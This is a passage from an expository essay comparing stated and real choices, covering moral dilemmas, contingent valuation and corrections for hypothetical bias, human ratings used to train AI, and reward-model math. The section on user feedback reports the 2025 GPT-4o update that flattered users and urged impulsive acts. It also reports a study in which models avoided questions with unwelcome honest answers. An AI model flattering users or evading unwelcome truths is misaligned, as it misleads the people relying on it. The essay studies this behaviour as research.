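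It is impressive that answers to a few hypothetical trolley problems predict anything after four years, but it is less clear what they predict, because some of the scenarios are hardly dilemmas. If five bonuses are on the main track and none on the side track, pulling the lever hurts nobody. Someone who doesn't pull it may be spiteful or may have misread the picture. When Dickinson looked only at scenarios with bonuses on both tracks, where saving the larger number means sacrificing the smaller, the link for utilitarians fell to 7 points and was no longer significant by the usual two-sided test. About 87% of people were utilitarian in all of these scenarios, so there were again few differences to predict.

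Each choice was also unlikely to have real consequences. If Dickinson drew only one group, as his description suggests, each person had about a 1 in 300 chance of being the one whose decision counted, and each of their 15 choices had about a 1 in 4,500 chance. The decisions were formally real, but participants had little reason to treat them differently from hypothetical ones. The link might be weaker if each choice were certain to cost someone $100.

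The experiment shows that hypothetical and real choices can give different pictures of who behaves well, but it does not measure average hypothetical bias, because the hypothetical trolley dilemmas involved deaths and the real ones involved destroying money. In Dickinson's earlier study, people with darker personality traits, such as sadism and psychopathy, made more immoral choices in hypothetical dilemmas but not when real bonuses were at stake, when they may even have committed fewer immoral omissions. In the mouse experiment, psychopathy was similarly associated with approval of sacrifice on the questionnaire but had no meaningful relationship with pressing the button.

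People who scored high on a test of cognitive reflection, which uses puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong, were less likely than others to be utilitarian when the lives were imaginary but more likely when the bonuses were real. Overall, past utilitarian answers still predicted later ones. A psychologist who relied on the hypothetical answers could therefore have predicted individual choices slightly better than chance and still been wrong about whether reflective people are more utilitarian.

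## Pledges to pay for public goods, and how economists correct them

Exaggerated answers can still show a psychologist which people are kinder, as long as everyone exaggerates about equally, but a government deciding whether to clean up a river needs to know how much people would actually pay. Since the 1970s, economists have compared what people say they would pay with what they do pay, and have tried many ways of correcting for the difference.

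Economists' main survey method for valuing public goods is contingent valuation. Researchers describe a good that nobody can buy in a shop, such as clean water or the survival of a species, and explain how people would pay for it, perhaps through a tax. They then ask respondents whether they would pay a given sum, or how much they would pay at most.

Economists can sometimes estimate what a public good is worth to people without asking them. For example, the money anglers spend on traveling to a lake shows roughly what fishing there is worth to them. But people can also care about a rainforest they will never visit. Whitehead (2024) explains in *Review of Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods* that no behavior reveals such "non-use values", so only surveys can measure them. These values are also the closest to a moral motive, because the people who pay get nothing for themselves.

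A lot of money can depend on the answers. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, lawyers had to put a figure on the damage. Exxon hired economists to discredit contingent valuation, while many of the method's defenders worked for the State of Alaska. After the *Deepwater Horizon* spill, BP funded a book of critical studies. Whitehead wrote a very hostile review of it, but he had worked on a survey for Florida's case against BP, so both sides had an interest in the outcome.

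The Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources* explains that the rules for recovering damages under the federal Superfund program recognize contingent valuation. But according to a legal chapter in the BP book, courts rejected survey estimates in two of three cases, and in the third the jury preferred a higher figure based on travel costs. A survey estimate did play a part in Exxon's out-of-court settlement.

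### How much people exaggerate

Researchers usually divide the average stated payment by the average real one. A ratio of 1 means no bias, and a ratio of 2 means people said they would pay twice what they actually paid.

Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, collected 83 ratios of hypothetical to actual payments from 28 studies. The mean was 2.60, close to the average List and Gallet found in 29 studies in 2001, but the median was 1.35. The ratios ranged from 0.76 to 25, with a standard deviation of 3.52. The ten highest averaged 10.3, and the other 73 averaged 1.54.

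Larger reviews found similar ratios of hypothetical to real values. Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2020), in *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias*, found a mean ratio of 2.11, a median of 1.41 and a standard deviation of 2.44 in 462 comparisons. Excluding surveys that used some correction, the mean was 2.52 and the median 1.58. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, found that people in 131 studies overstated what they would pay almost twofold on average. Kanya (2019) reports a higher average of 3.2 from 159 comparisons, with ratios between 0.7 and 11.8.

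People in a typical uncorrected survey exaggerate by roughly 35% to 60%, and in a few surveys by far more. Murphy and colleagues could not find what the extreme cases had in common, so any single divisor is risky. The US agency NOAA, which convened a panel of experts after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, used a divisor of two. Dividing by two would have given figures that were too low in about 70% of the comparisons that Murphy and colleagues collected.

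They also found more bias when people named larger sums. Their simplest model implies a ratio of about 1 when people say $10, 1.5 when they say $21.50 and 2 when they say $32.50. Part of this pattern is probably built into the measure, because exaggeration raises both the stated sum and the ratio.

### Do people exaggerate more about moral goods?

If people exaggerate to look good, they should do it more for public goods, such as a rainforest, than for private ones, such as a box of strawberries. The evidence is mixed. List and Gallet found more bias for public goods, as did Penn and Hu. Murphy and colleagues found this in only some versions of their analysis. Foster and Burrows, in *Hypothetical bias*, a chapter of the BP book, found more bias for private goods. In the data of Atozou and colleagues, the medians were nearly the same, 1.39 for public goods and 1.41 for private ones, and the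 type of good made no significant difference.

However, someone may support a public good out of self-interest rather than morality, such as a cycle path she wants to use. An experiment for the US Environmental Protection Agency, reported by Cummings and Osborne (1996) in *Valuing Environmental Damages with Stated Preference Methods*, comes closer to separating these motives. Groups of people, many of them students in Atlanta, voted on whether everyone in the room should give $10 to a cause. If more than half voted yes, everyone paid, including those who had voted no. Other groups only imagined the vote, and some of these first heard a warning about exaggeration. The table shows how many voted yes.

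| What the $10 would pay for | Imaginary vote | Imaginary vote after a warning | Real vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainforest in Costa Rica | 68% | 48% | 49% |
| A guide to polluted wells for poor families in New Mexico | 46% | 35% | 30% |
| Wild land in Georgia | 43% | 27% | 25% |
| A walking and cycling trail in Atlanta | 22% | not tried | 24% |

People exaggerated their support for three of the causes by 17 to 19 percentage points, but not their support for the trail, which they were most likely to use. This would be expected if people overstate their moral motives more than their selfish ones. But the evidence comes from only one trail and 146 voters, and it is compatible with a bias of up to about 12 points for the trail. Cummings and Osborne noted that the trail was local but did not explain the difference.

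### Warning people first

The warning in this experiment took about five minutes to read aloud. The experimenter explained that people tend to vote yes more often when the money is imaginary, suggested why, reminded everyone of other things they could do with $10, and asked them to vote as if they would really have to pay. Economists call this "cheap talk" because nothing said in it is binding. *Unbiased Value Estimates for Environmental Goods* (Taylor and Cummings, 1999) made it popular.

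The original script included the results of earlier votes on the same cause, so people might have copied the real voters. Cummings and Osborne therefore tried a script without those results in a vote on the wells in New Mexico. It was just as effective, with 34% voting yes.

Later results are less impressive. Crane (2018) reports in *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* that Penn and Hu estimate warnings remove 41% of the gap between stated and real payments. Warnings seem to work less well for small sums. Murphy, Stevens and Weatherhead (2004), in *Is Cheap Talk Effective at Eliminating Hypothetical Bias in a Provision Point*, asked students in Massachusetts for between $3 and $30 to put up signs on a nearby mountain. Without a warning, 32% agreed to an imaginary payment and 3% to a real one. The warning made imaginary and real answers similar for larger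 sums, but at $3 and $6 half the students who heard it still agreed to an imaginary payment, compared with 11% of those who had to pay. Only two students agreed to pay real money, so these figures are rough. They may also overstate the bias, since giving was voluntary and a student who valued the signs could let others pay for them.

The same paper describes a shortened warning that made the bias worse, another that had no effect, and a long one that did not reduce the bias among experienced card dealers. Yet short warnings are now normal. *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*, by Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, examined 172 articles that published their scripts, and 78% of the scripts had between 51 and 200 words. Twelve of the articles tested whether the warning worked, and only three found that it clearly did. According to the review, those three compared hypothetical choices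 with and without a warning, and nobody paid. They show that a warning lowers people's answers, but not that it makes them accurate, since people who meant what they said may lower their answers too.

Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, found that warnings work better for public goods and when the true bias is larger. This limits the danger of overcorrection. It may also explain why warnings seemed to fail in some studies, which may have had little bias to remove.

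### Asking how sure people are

Researchers can also correct answers after people give them, by asking everyone who says yes how certain they are and counting the unsure ones as noes. This assumes that people who are unsure about an imaginary payment are the most likely to back out of a real one. Champ, Bishop and colleagues (1997), in *Using donation mechanisms to value nonuse benefits from public goods*, tried this with donations for removing dirt roads near the Grand Canyon, and thought it a promising way to find a minimum value for the public good.

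Suppose 200 people say whether they would pay £20 to protect a marsh, and 90 of them say yes. Another 200 get the same offer with real money, and 54 pay. The 90 people who said yes rate how certain they are that they would pay, from 1 to 10.

| Lowest certainty that counts as a yes | Yes answers left | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no recoding) | 90 | 45% |
| 6 | 74 | 37% |
| 8 | 54 | 27% |
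| 10 | 30 | 15% |

With a cutoff of 8, recoding turns 36 yeses into noes and gives exactly the real share, 27%. But the researcher knows that 8 is the right cutoff only because she also has the real payments. Counting only the people who were completely certain would have given little more than half the real share. The match also does not show that she recoded the right 36 people, since some of them might have paid and some of the most certain might not have.

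Recoding also can only lower the total, because researchers leave unsure noes as they are. For the trail in Atlanta, where people did not exaggerate, any recoding would have made the estimate worse.

On average the method works very well. Crane reports Penn and Hu's estimate that asking about certainty removes 99% of the gap. The estimates of Atozou and colleagues imply that it cuts the ratio of stated to real payments by about 47%, compared with about 25% for a warning. Recoding would bring a survey with a ratio of 2 down to 1.05, which is almost exactly right. But the same cut would lower the median uncorrected ratio of 1.58 to 0.83, an understatement of 17%, and would lower the mean ratio of 2.52 only to 1.32. The effect surely varies between surveys, but a correction that is right on average can easily be wrong for most of the surveys it is used on.

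Koford, in *What Differences Do Certainty and Cheap Talk Make*, found that recoding reduced stated values to between a quarter and a third of their original size. That reduction would be right if people had exaggerated three- or fourfold, but exaggeration that large is unusual. Koford also found that people who had heard a warning were more certain of their yeses, so recoding and warnings probably correct for some of the same people.

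This correction probably wouldn't work for moral refusals. A woman who says she would never hurt a stranger for money is unlikely to call herself unsure. If she is wrong about herself, as the students in Epley and Dunning's study were about their donations, asking how certain she is won't reveal the error.

### Oaths

Some researchers ask people to swear that they will answer truthfully. If breaking a promise feels bad, the oath may discourage people from exaggerating. This is plausible, but Atozou and colleagues give no separate estimate for oaths, and only four of their comparisons used any honesty-based technique, so there is no good average to compare with the other corrections.

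An oath can only correct the answers of people who know they are exaggerating. Someone who sincerely overestimates her own generosity can take the oath honestly and still overstate what she would pay. The oath could also lead a scrupulous person to name less than she would pay, to be sure of keeping her word.

### Telling people that their answers may count

Carson and Groves argued in 2007 that many surveys involve neither purely hypothetical nor real choices, because a government may read the results and act on them. Respondents who believe this have a reason to answer honestly, even though nobody collects money from them during the survey.

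Suppose a project is worth *v* to a woman and would cost her *c* in extra tax. If her yes raises the chance of the project by δ (delta), then saying yes is worth

δ(*v* − *c*)

to her. With *v* at £8 and *c* at £20, a yes loses her £12 × δ. However small δ is, she does better to say no, for the same reason that a low implementation probability should make no difference to someone who cares only about outcomes. If δ is zero, she can say anything.

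The argument depends on the tax being compulsory. If the survey is about a voluntary fund, her yes makes it more likely that someone will set up the fund, and she can still refuse to give later. Saying yes is then worth £8 × δ, so she has an incentive to exaggerate. Lewis, Richardson and Schuhmann (2025) list the usual conditions as a single yes-or-no question, a payment that nobody can escape and a survey that has consequences.

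Penn and Hu estimate that stressing the consequences of respondents' answers removes 95% of the gap, though this figure probably rests on fewer studies than the one for warnings. Atozou and colleagues had only 17 comparisons that asked explicitly about consequences, against 79 with a warning. Respondents may also not believe that their answers will have consequences. Researchers can ask them and leave out the doubters, but people who expect a survey to matter may also be the ones who care most about the marsh.

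Moral goods raise a deeper problem, which also arises with votes that almost never count. If δ is one in a thousand, the wrong answer costs the woman only 1.2p, so even a slight wish to take the moral side is enough to make her say yes.

### Combining many stated choices with a few real ones

Cummings and Osborne also tried using a real-money vote to teach people not to exaggerate. A group held an imaginary vote on the land in Georgia, saw the result, and voted on it again for real. They then held an imaginary vote on the wells in New Mexico. In that vote, 22% said yes, compared with 46% of people without this experience and 30% of people who had to pay. When the causes were swapped, 28% supported the land in Georgia, compared with 43% of people without the experience and 25% of people who had to pay. One real vote seems to have been enough to stop people exaggerating about a different cause.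 It may have made them too cautious about the wells, although the difference from the real vote could be due to chance.

Joint estimation uses real choices in a similar way, but corrects the answers with a statistical model instead of correcting the respondents. Whitehead describes a fairly large literature on combining the two kinds of data. In a simple version, the chance that someone really pays *c* for good *j* is

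1/(1 + e^(−s(v_j − c)))

and the chance that they say they would pay is

1/(1 + e^(−t(v_j + b − c)))

Here v_j is what good j is worth to people, which is the same in both formulas, *b* is how much they exaggerate that value, and *s* and *t* are how consistent they are in real and hypothetical choices, respectively. Researchers can easily collect thousands of hypothetical answers about many goods, but those answers alone only give the sum v_j + *b*. A few real choices about some of the same goods are enough to estimate *b*, which researchers can then subtract from the sum for every good.

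This works only if people exaggerate in the same way about every good. Suppose a survey gives values of £30, £24 and £12 for a wetland, a river and a footpath, and real choices show that the river is worth £14. The table compares two ways of using the river's result to correct the other two values.

| | Stated value | Everyone adds £10 | Everyone multiplies by the same factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wetland | £30 | £20 | £17.50 |
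| River | £24 | £14 | £14 |
| Footpath | £12 | £2 | £7 |

Both columns fit the river perfectly but give very different values for the footpath. If people are honest about footpaths, as they seem to have been about the trail in Atlanta, the footpath's true value is £12 and both corrections are far too large. Real choices on a second and third good would reveal the mistake, so a researcher who can collect only a few should spread them over different kinds of goods instead of using them all on one. The same would apply to joint estimation on the data that train AI systems.

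Economists have the least data on real choices for the goods that matter most in the oil cases. People make no purchases that show what a distant coastline is worth to them, so researchers have to set up real payments themselves. They can do this with payments of $10, but a correction that works at $10 may not work for larger sums. In the experiment with signs on a mountain, Murphy and colleagues found that even the effect of a warning differed between $3 and $30.

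## Human choices and ratings used to train AI systems

AI developers can collect huge numbers of opinions, but they have few records of choices in which anyone had to give something up. Economists face much the same problem when they estimate the value of a distant coastline.

Simon Willison's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* quotes OpenAI's 2025 description of how it updates the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains a base model on ideal answers that people have written. It then uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that score well on various signals, some of which come from ordinary users. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company sets out principles in a document and uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach the model how to apply them. Developers also pay annotators to read two or more answers to the same question and pick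 the best or score each one.

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has found a wallet with £200 in it. One answer advises him to hand it in, and another tells him to keep the cash. An annotator comparing them earns the same fee whichever answer she prefers. The fee gets her to read the answers, but her judgment about the wallet is still hypothetical because she doesn't bear the consequences of her choice. The Americans who priced imaginary shocks online didn't bear the consequences of their choices either.

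A rater's judgments are only partly hypothetical. If she marks an answer down because it is tedious, she had to read it herself. The difficulty arises when she judges conduct that would require someone to give up money, time or comfort.

The rater is also judging what a chatbot should tell someone else, not predicting what she would do herself. She could sincerely prefer the honest advice and still keep a wallet she found. Her judgment has one real consequence, in that it may enter the training data, but it is one of a great many. Like a voter in a large election, she has little influence on the result, so even a slight wish to take the moral side can decide her choice.

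### What ratings reward

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what people say they want from AI systems with how they score the answers. They used PRISM, a public dataset that other researchers collected in late 2023. Their analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 answers from 21 models. The participants went through these steps:

1. They rated from 0 to 100 how important it was to them that answers be factual, safe, creative and so on.
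2. They started up to seven conversations. In each one, up to four models answered the opening message.
3. They scored each of these answers from 1 to 100.
4. After the conversation, they rated their favorite answer on the same qualities and said how much each quality had mattered in choosing it.

Participants said they cared most about helpfulness (90 out of 100 on average) and factual accuracy (89). Safety averaged 81, and reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54.

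Length had the strongest link with the scores, although the survey had not asked about it. An answer one standard deviation longer than others to the same message scored 5.6 points higher, controlling for the model that wrote it and other features. Relevance to the message added 3.7 points, lists and headings added 1.9, and language typical of refusals subtracted 2.1. Cautious phrases made almost no difference.

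Counting cautious phrases is a poor way to measure safety, because the count had almost no relationship with how safe participants thought an answer was. The result therefore doesn't show that people who say they care about safety ignore it when they rate answers. Text-based measures of most of the other qualities had the same problem. On average, people who gave a quality higher priority did not clearly favor answers that scored higher on Chen and colleagues' text-based measure of it, but they did favor models that other participants considered strong on that quality. Part of the apparent gap between stated priorities and ratings therefore came from how the researchers measured the qualities, much as the response format explained part of the gap in the £20 experiment.

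People's specific requests were more informative than their general priorities. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. But knowing about the individual rarely helped predict which answer they would prefer. A model fitted to everyone's ratings ordered 65.8% of answer pairs correctly. The most useful personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while a better general model raised it by 1.11. People differed consistently in what they rewarded, but about six conversations each provided too little data to identify individual preferences.

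The effect of length on ratings probably carries over to moral questions. In PRISM, length counted for even more in conversations about controversial topics, where each standard deviation of length was worth an extra 1.7 points. An annotator may prefer the advice to return a wallet because it is honest, or because it is longer and has a neat list. Ratings of moral advice may therefore partly measure how thorough the advice looks.

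The gap between the priorities people state in a survey and their ratings of answers does not show what they would give up for a principle. Chen and colleagues call the ratings "revealed" preferences because participants were reacting to actual answers. But participants give up nothing by scoring an honest answer highly or by rating honesty highly in a survey.

### Thumbs from people with real questions

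Feedback from ordinary users looks closer to a choice with real stakes, because they may act on the answers. But training on this feedback went badly wrong in 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says that on April 25 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model too agreeable. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

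Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that the changes weakened the main reward signal. OpenAI also said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an account of the episode, some testers had warned that the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well in trials comparing it with the old version.

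Users give up nothing when they click to rate a chatbot's advice, and they usually do it before they know how the advice will turn out. Suppose a woman asks whether to leave her job to start a business, and the chatbot calls her plan brilliant. She clicks thumbs-up that evening and runs out of money a year later. Although she had a real stake in the advice, she rated it too early for her feedback to reflect that.

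On moral questions, users' clicks could even have the opposite bias from annotators' judgments. An annotator loses nothing by favoring the wallet's return, but the man who found it may be happier to hear that he can keep the £200. This is only a guess, because OpenAI's account is about flattery and gives no figures for moral advice.

More recent models still behave as if they want to avoid giving unwelcome news. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) let 20 models choose which of two questions to answer, then had them answer it. All 20 tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the asker would dislike. The size of the effect implies that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven. The experiment did not test the cause, though user feedback is an obvious possibility.

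### Two choices or a written instruction

A developer could have an AI system learn from people's choices instead of their opinions about answers. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared this with asking people to describe what they want. Their 267 participants each made 13 choices between lotteries, wrote an instruction telling an AI agent how to choose for them, and then made 13 new choices themselves. The model Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict the new choices from either the first 13 choices or the instruction.

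| What the model had to go on | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instruction | 71% |
| An instruction that an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |

As few as two choices could do as well as the instruction if they were between lotteries that were hard to compare or that exposed common inconsistencies, but two easy choices were not enough. The model was right 65% of the time without knowing anything about the person. Instructions raised this to 71%, a gain of about six points, and choices raised it to 74%, a gain of about nine.

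People mainly seem to have had trouble putting their preferences into words, since most of the gap disappeared when an AI wrote the instruction from the same choices. Participants were also poor judges of which method suited them. When the two methods differed in accuracy, only 56% chose the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance.

Some of this should apply to moral tradeoffs. Few people could name the sum for which they would let a mouse die, but a couple of well-chosen offers would narrow it down. On the Bonn list, which ran from €0 to €200, an offer of €100 followed by one of €50 or €150 would place most people's price within a range of €50. We would learn much less about someone who refuses every offer.

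However, nobody has to feel ashamed of choosing one lottery over another. Participants could also win real money based on their choices or their instruction, so they had a reason to be honest in both. The experiment measured how well people can express a preference and had no group making unpaid choices. Ellis and Huang leave the effect of wanting to give respectable answers to future research. If the bribes were imaginary, two choices might work no better than an instruction saying "never take bribes", because a person can exaggerate in either.

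When a person's choices conflict with their instruction, which one an AI agent follows depends on the model. Ellis and Huang gave agents both and looked at cases where each alone led to a different prediction. Claude followed the instruction in 67% of these cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%. Ellis and Huang suggest that the companies' training methods explain the difference. If the same held for moral choices, a man who wrote that he would never lie for money, but had done so several times, might get a more honest agent from one company than from the other.

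### Turning down money to teach an AI

In some experiments, people make moral choices with real money and know that an AI system will learn from those choices. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. After a rejection, neither player gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but many people reject offers of less than about 30% of the sum.

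In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) first tested 213 people online. Each responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half from other people and half from an AI. About half the participants learned that their responses would train an AI they would meet in a later session. Their bonus was 5% of what they earned in one randomly drawn round, so a $3 offer was worth 15 cents.

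People who thought they were training an AI rejected significantly more offers of $3 or less. The test statistics imply a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Their motive could have been selfish, since an AI that had learned to make fair offers would pay them more in the later session. In a second experiment, Treiman and colleagues therefore told some people that only others would encounter the AI they trained. These people rejected about as many unfair offers as those who expected to encounter the AI themselves. Both groups differed from the control group by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, more than in the first experiment.

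Rejecting all 12 unfair offers lowered a person's expected bonus by only 5 cents. The design also favored teaching the AI over earning money, because participants could assume that every response would train the AI, while each had only a 1 in 24 chance of affecting their pay. Suppose a woman values each lesson in fairness at half a cent. Rejecting a $2 offer would cost her 10 cents if that round were drawn, or 0.4 cents on average, so she rejects it. If every round paid, she would accept it. The man with the bribe looked more principled at low odds for the same reason.

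Image concerns could also account for some of the difference, because participants who were training an AI may have felt watched. In every round, they saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder that the AI would learn from the offer. The control group saw neither.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports the same shift across five experiments, whether or not people could benefit from the training. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People who had trained an AI continued to behave differently when they played again, even though they were told that their responses would no longer train anything. Treiman and colleagues conclude that these participants had formed a habit. In the university's article, Kool warns that participants may never have thought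 about the AI's future behavior, and that the setting may simply have brought out a natural dislike of unfair offers.

A follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), supports his caution. Participants trained an AI that would respond to offers instead of making them. Those who would later make offers to this AI had a selfish reason to teach it to accept low ones, and they would also earn more immediately by accepting low offers themselves. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on working out what would earn them the most.

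A developer who recorded only these choices would overestimate how often people ordinarily reject unfair offers, even though real money was at stake. Responses may also depend on whether the offer comes from a person or an AI. In 2023, Treiman and colleagues found no difference between responses to the two. But *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports that people dealing with an AI made choices that lowered payoffs in all five of its games. Treiman's participants saw only simple icons for both kinds of partner, which may have made the distinction easy to ignore.

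### When the trainer may get the smaller share

Treiman's participants did not know how the AI would learn from them. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, explained to participants how the algorithm would learn and let them see the learning affect their pay. They recruited 322 students in Frankfurt and put them in pairs. After both had earned points in tedious tasks, one became the dictator and chose 30 times between two ways of splitting points, with 100 points worth €1. One of these choices paid out. An algorithm trained on all 30 choices then made another in the dictator's place, which also paid out. Students earned about €13 on average.

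Each of the 161 dictators faced one of five versions. The last column covers only the choices in which one option was better for the dictator and the other was better for the receiver.

| Whom the algorithm's choices affected | Selfish choices, all | Selfish choices, in conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| This pair | 70% | 66% |
| This pair and a later pair | 71% | 68% |
| Both pairs, and the dictator also earned half of what the later dictator got | 73% | 73% |
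| Both pairs, but the dictator might earn half of what the later receiver got instead | 59% | 48% |
| This pair, but the algorithm's payoffs might be swapped | 64% | 58% |

Dictators were not noticeably less selfish when they knew that the algorithm would also decide for strangers. But with about 34 people in each group, the true effect could be anything from 7 points less selfishness to 9 points more. Selfish choices fell from 73% to 59% when the dictators had a 50% chance of earning the later receiver's share instead of the later dictator's (p < 0.001).

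Self-interest explains part of that drop, since anyone who may end up with the receiver's share has a reason to make it larger. Klockmann and colleagues estimated how much weight dictators gave to the receiver's payoff, on a scale where 0 means none and 0.5 means as much as to their own. The possible swap would lead a purely selfish person to act as if this weight had risen by about 0.1. The weight rose from −0.04 to 0.25 when the receiver was ahead and from 0.34 to 0.51 when the receiver was behind. The first rise is clearly larger than self-interest can explain, but self-interest could explain most of the second. Klockmann and colleagues suggest that not knowing which side they would be on made people think about fairness, as in John Rawls's thought experiment about choosing the rules of a society without knowing one's place in it.

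Klockmann's experiment shows only how much it matters who is affected, because all of its dictators, including those in the first row, knew that they were training an algorithm. Treiman's control group was not training anything, so the finding that training an AI for strangers was enough to change people's behavior need not conflict with Klockmann's results. The two experiments agree fairly well on how much it matters who is affected, since Treiman's participants also behaved much the same whether they or strangers would encounter the AI.

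Annotators resemble the dictators in the second row, whose choices affected strangers without changing their own pay. Unlike those dictators, who had to give up points to teach the algorithm generosity, annotators can teach it without losing any pay.

### Language models in place of people

Developers can also replace some human feedback with model judgments, for example by having a model check answers against written principles. These judgments are hypothetical too, and they can be unstable. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models about general principles, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then gave them specific cases, such as a self-driving car about to hit five pedestrians. The share of answers that followed a given principle shifted by 37 percentage points on average for GPT-4.1 and by 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some of these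 shifts are reasonable, since one of the cases involves sacrificing two people instead of one. But Gu and colleagues found that minor changes in wording could often reverse a choice.

Researchers also use models to predict how people will behave. Models learn from text in which people often praise generosity without giving anything up, so they might overestimate how generous people will be. *General Social Agents* (2025) partially tests this with six dictator games that the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin had run with people. In five of the games, the human dictators were divided between the two options, "Left" and "Right", and in the other, everyone chose "Right". Without special instructions, the models chose "Right" in nearly every game.

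The models clearly failed to predict how much people disagree. They may also have predicted too much generosity, but their strong tendency to choose "Right" could have other causes. Wang and colleagues found that several models favored an option simply because of its position. Researchers can separate these explanations by swapping the order of the options and comparing the models' predictions with the choices of people who had real money at stake.

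How accurate a model looks depends on which people it is compared with. If a model predicted that dictators with £5 would give away 42%, it would look very accurate compared with the unpaid group in the British experiment, but it would overstate by about a third the generosity of the people who were certain to be paid.

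## What a preference learner can take from each kind of data

When developers train a reward model on human comparisons, they usually fit a version of the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952. It gives every option a score, called its reward. The chance that someone picks option A over option B is

1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the two rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. This is the same S-shaped curve that Yu and colleagues used for choices about shocks. It also works backwards. If a share *P* of people choose A, the difference in reward is ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)), which statisticians call the log-odds.

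*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general version, Boltzmann rationality, as the most common model of human choice in AI alignment research. It includes the consistency parameter β from Yu and colleagues' formula. From choices between two options, a learner can infer only β multiplied by the difference in value. A log-odds of 0.36 could therefore reflect a slight preference that people follow fairly consistently or a strong one that they follow erratically.

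### Four rewards for one donation

In the Bonn experiment, participants could give up €100 to pay for tuberculosis treatment expected to save a life. For each group, the table shows the reward difference that a Bradley-Terry model would infer from the share who gave up the money.

| How people chose | Gave up €100 | Reward of donation minus cash | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price list, private | 48.3% | −0.07 | −0.36 to 0.23 |
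| Single offer, private | 58.8% | 0.36 | 0.05 to 0.67 |
| Single offer, observed | 62.5% | 0.51 | 0.21 to 0.82 |
| Price list, observed | 71.9% | 0.94 | 0.61 to 1.27 |

A reward model fitted to the first row would score the cash above the donation, while one fitted to any other row would score the donation higher. Using real stakes therefore doesn't determine even which option the model scores higher. The −0.07 is too close to zero to prove that the sign really changes, but the first and last rows clearly differ. The odds of choosing the donation were 2.7 times as high on the observed list as on the private one.

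Training can magnify a small difference like this. A reward difference of −0.07 corresponds to people taking the cash 52% of the time, but an AI system that picks the option with the higher reward takes it every time.

The gap looks just as large in euros. If we draw the Bradley-Terry curve through the shares of people who refused €100 and €200 on each price list, the typical switching price is about €93 in private and €179 in front of the committee.

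A developer who pooled the data from all 697 participants would get a reward difference of 0.42. That number describes none of the four groups, and it would have been different if the experimenters had recruited more people for one of them. An average over a large collection of feedback has the same weakness, because it depends on how much of each kind the developer collected.

The formula also treats a divided group like a single undecided person. A reward difference near zero could mean that everyone is nearly indifferent, or that half the people would never take the cash and the other half always would. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a third possibility, a "preferential gap", in which a person prefers neither option but doesn't find them equally good either. Someone who can't compare a life with €100 might pick almost at random. A single reward cannot represent that state, and a developer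 who saw only the 48.3% couldn't detect it.

### When everybody refuses

Suppose researchers offer a woman money to hide a failing gearbox from the person buying her car. They make 21 offers, from €0 to €200 in steps of €10, and she refuses them all. In a Bradley-Terry model, the chance that she refuses an offer of *m* euros is

1/(1 + e^(−s(w − m)))

where *w* is what honesty in this sale is worth to her in euros, and so her switching price, and *s* is how consistent she is. Take *s* to be 0.05, which means that she refuses an offer €20 below her price 73% of the time. The usual way to estimate *w* is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value that makes her actual answers most probable.

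| Value of *w* | Probability of 21 refusals |
|---|---|
| €200 | 13% |
| €300 | 98.3% |
| €400 | 99.99% |
| €1,000 | closer still to 100% |

The probability keeps rising as *w* increases and never quite reaches 100%, so no finite value is the best. In practice developers avoid this with a regularizer, a penalty that stops estimates from becoming extreme. A common one subtracts *w*²/(2τ²) from the logarithm of the probability, where τ (tau) is roughly how large a weight the developer considers normal. Here is what the same 21 refusals then imply:

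| Weight the developer considers normal (τ) | Estimated *w* |
|---|---|
| €100 | €232 |
| €1,000 | €320 |
| €10,000 | €407 |
| €100,000 | €495 |

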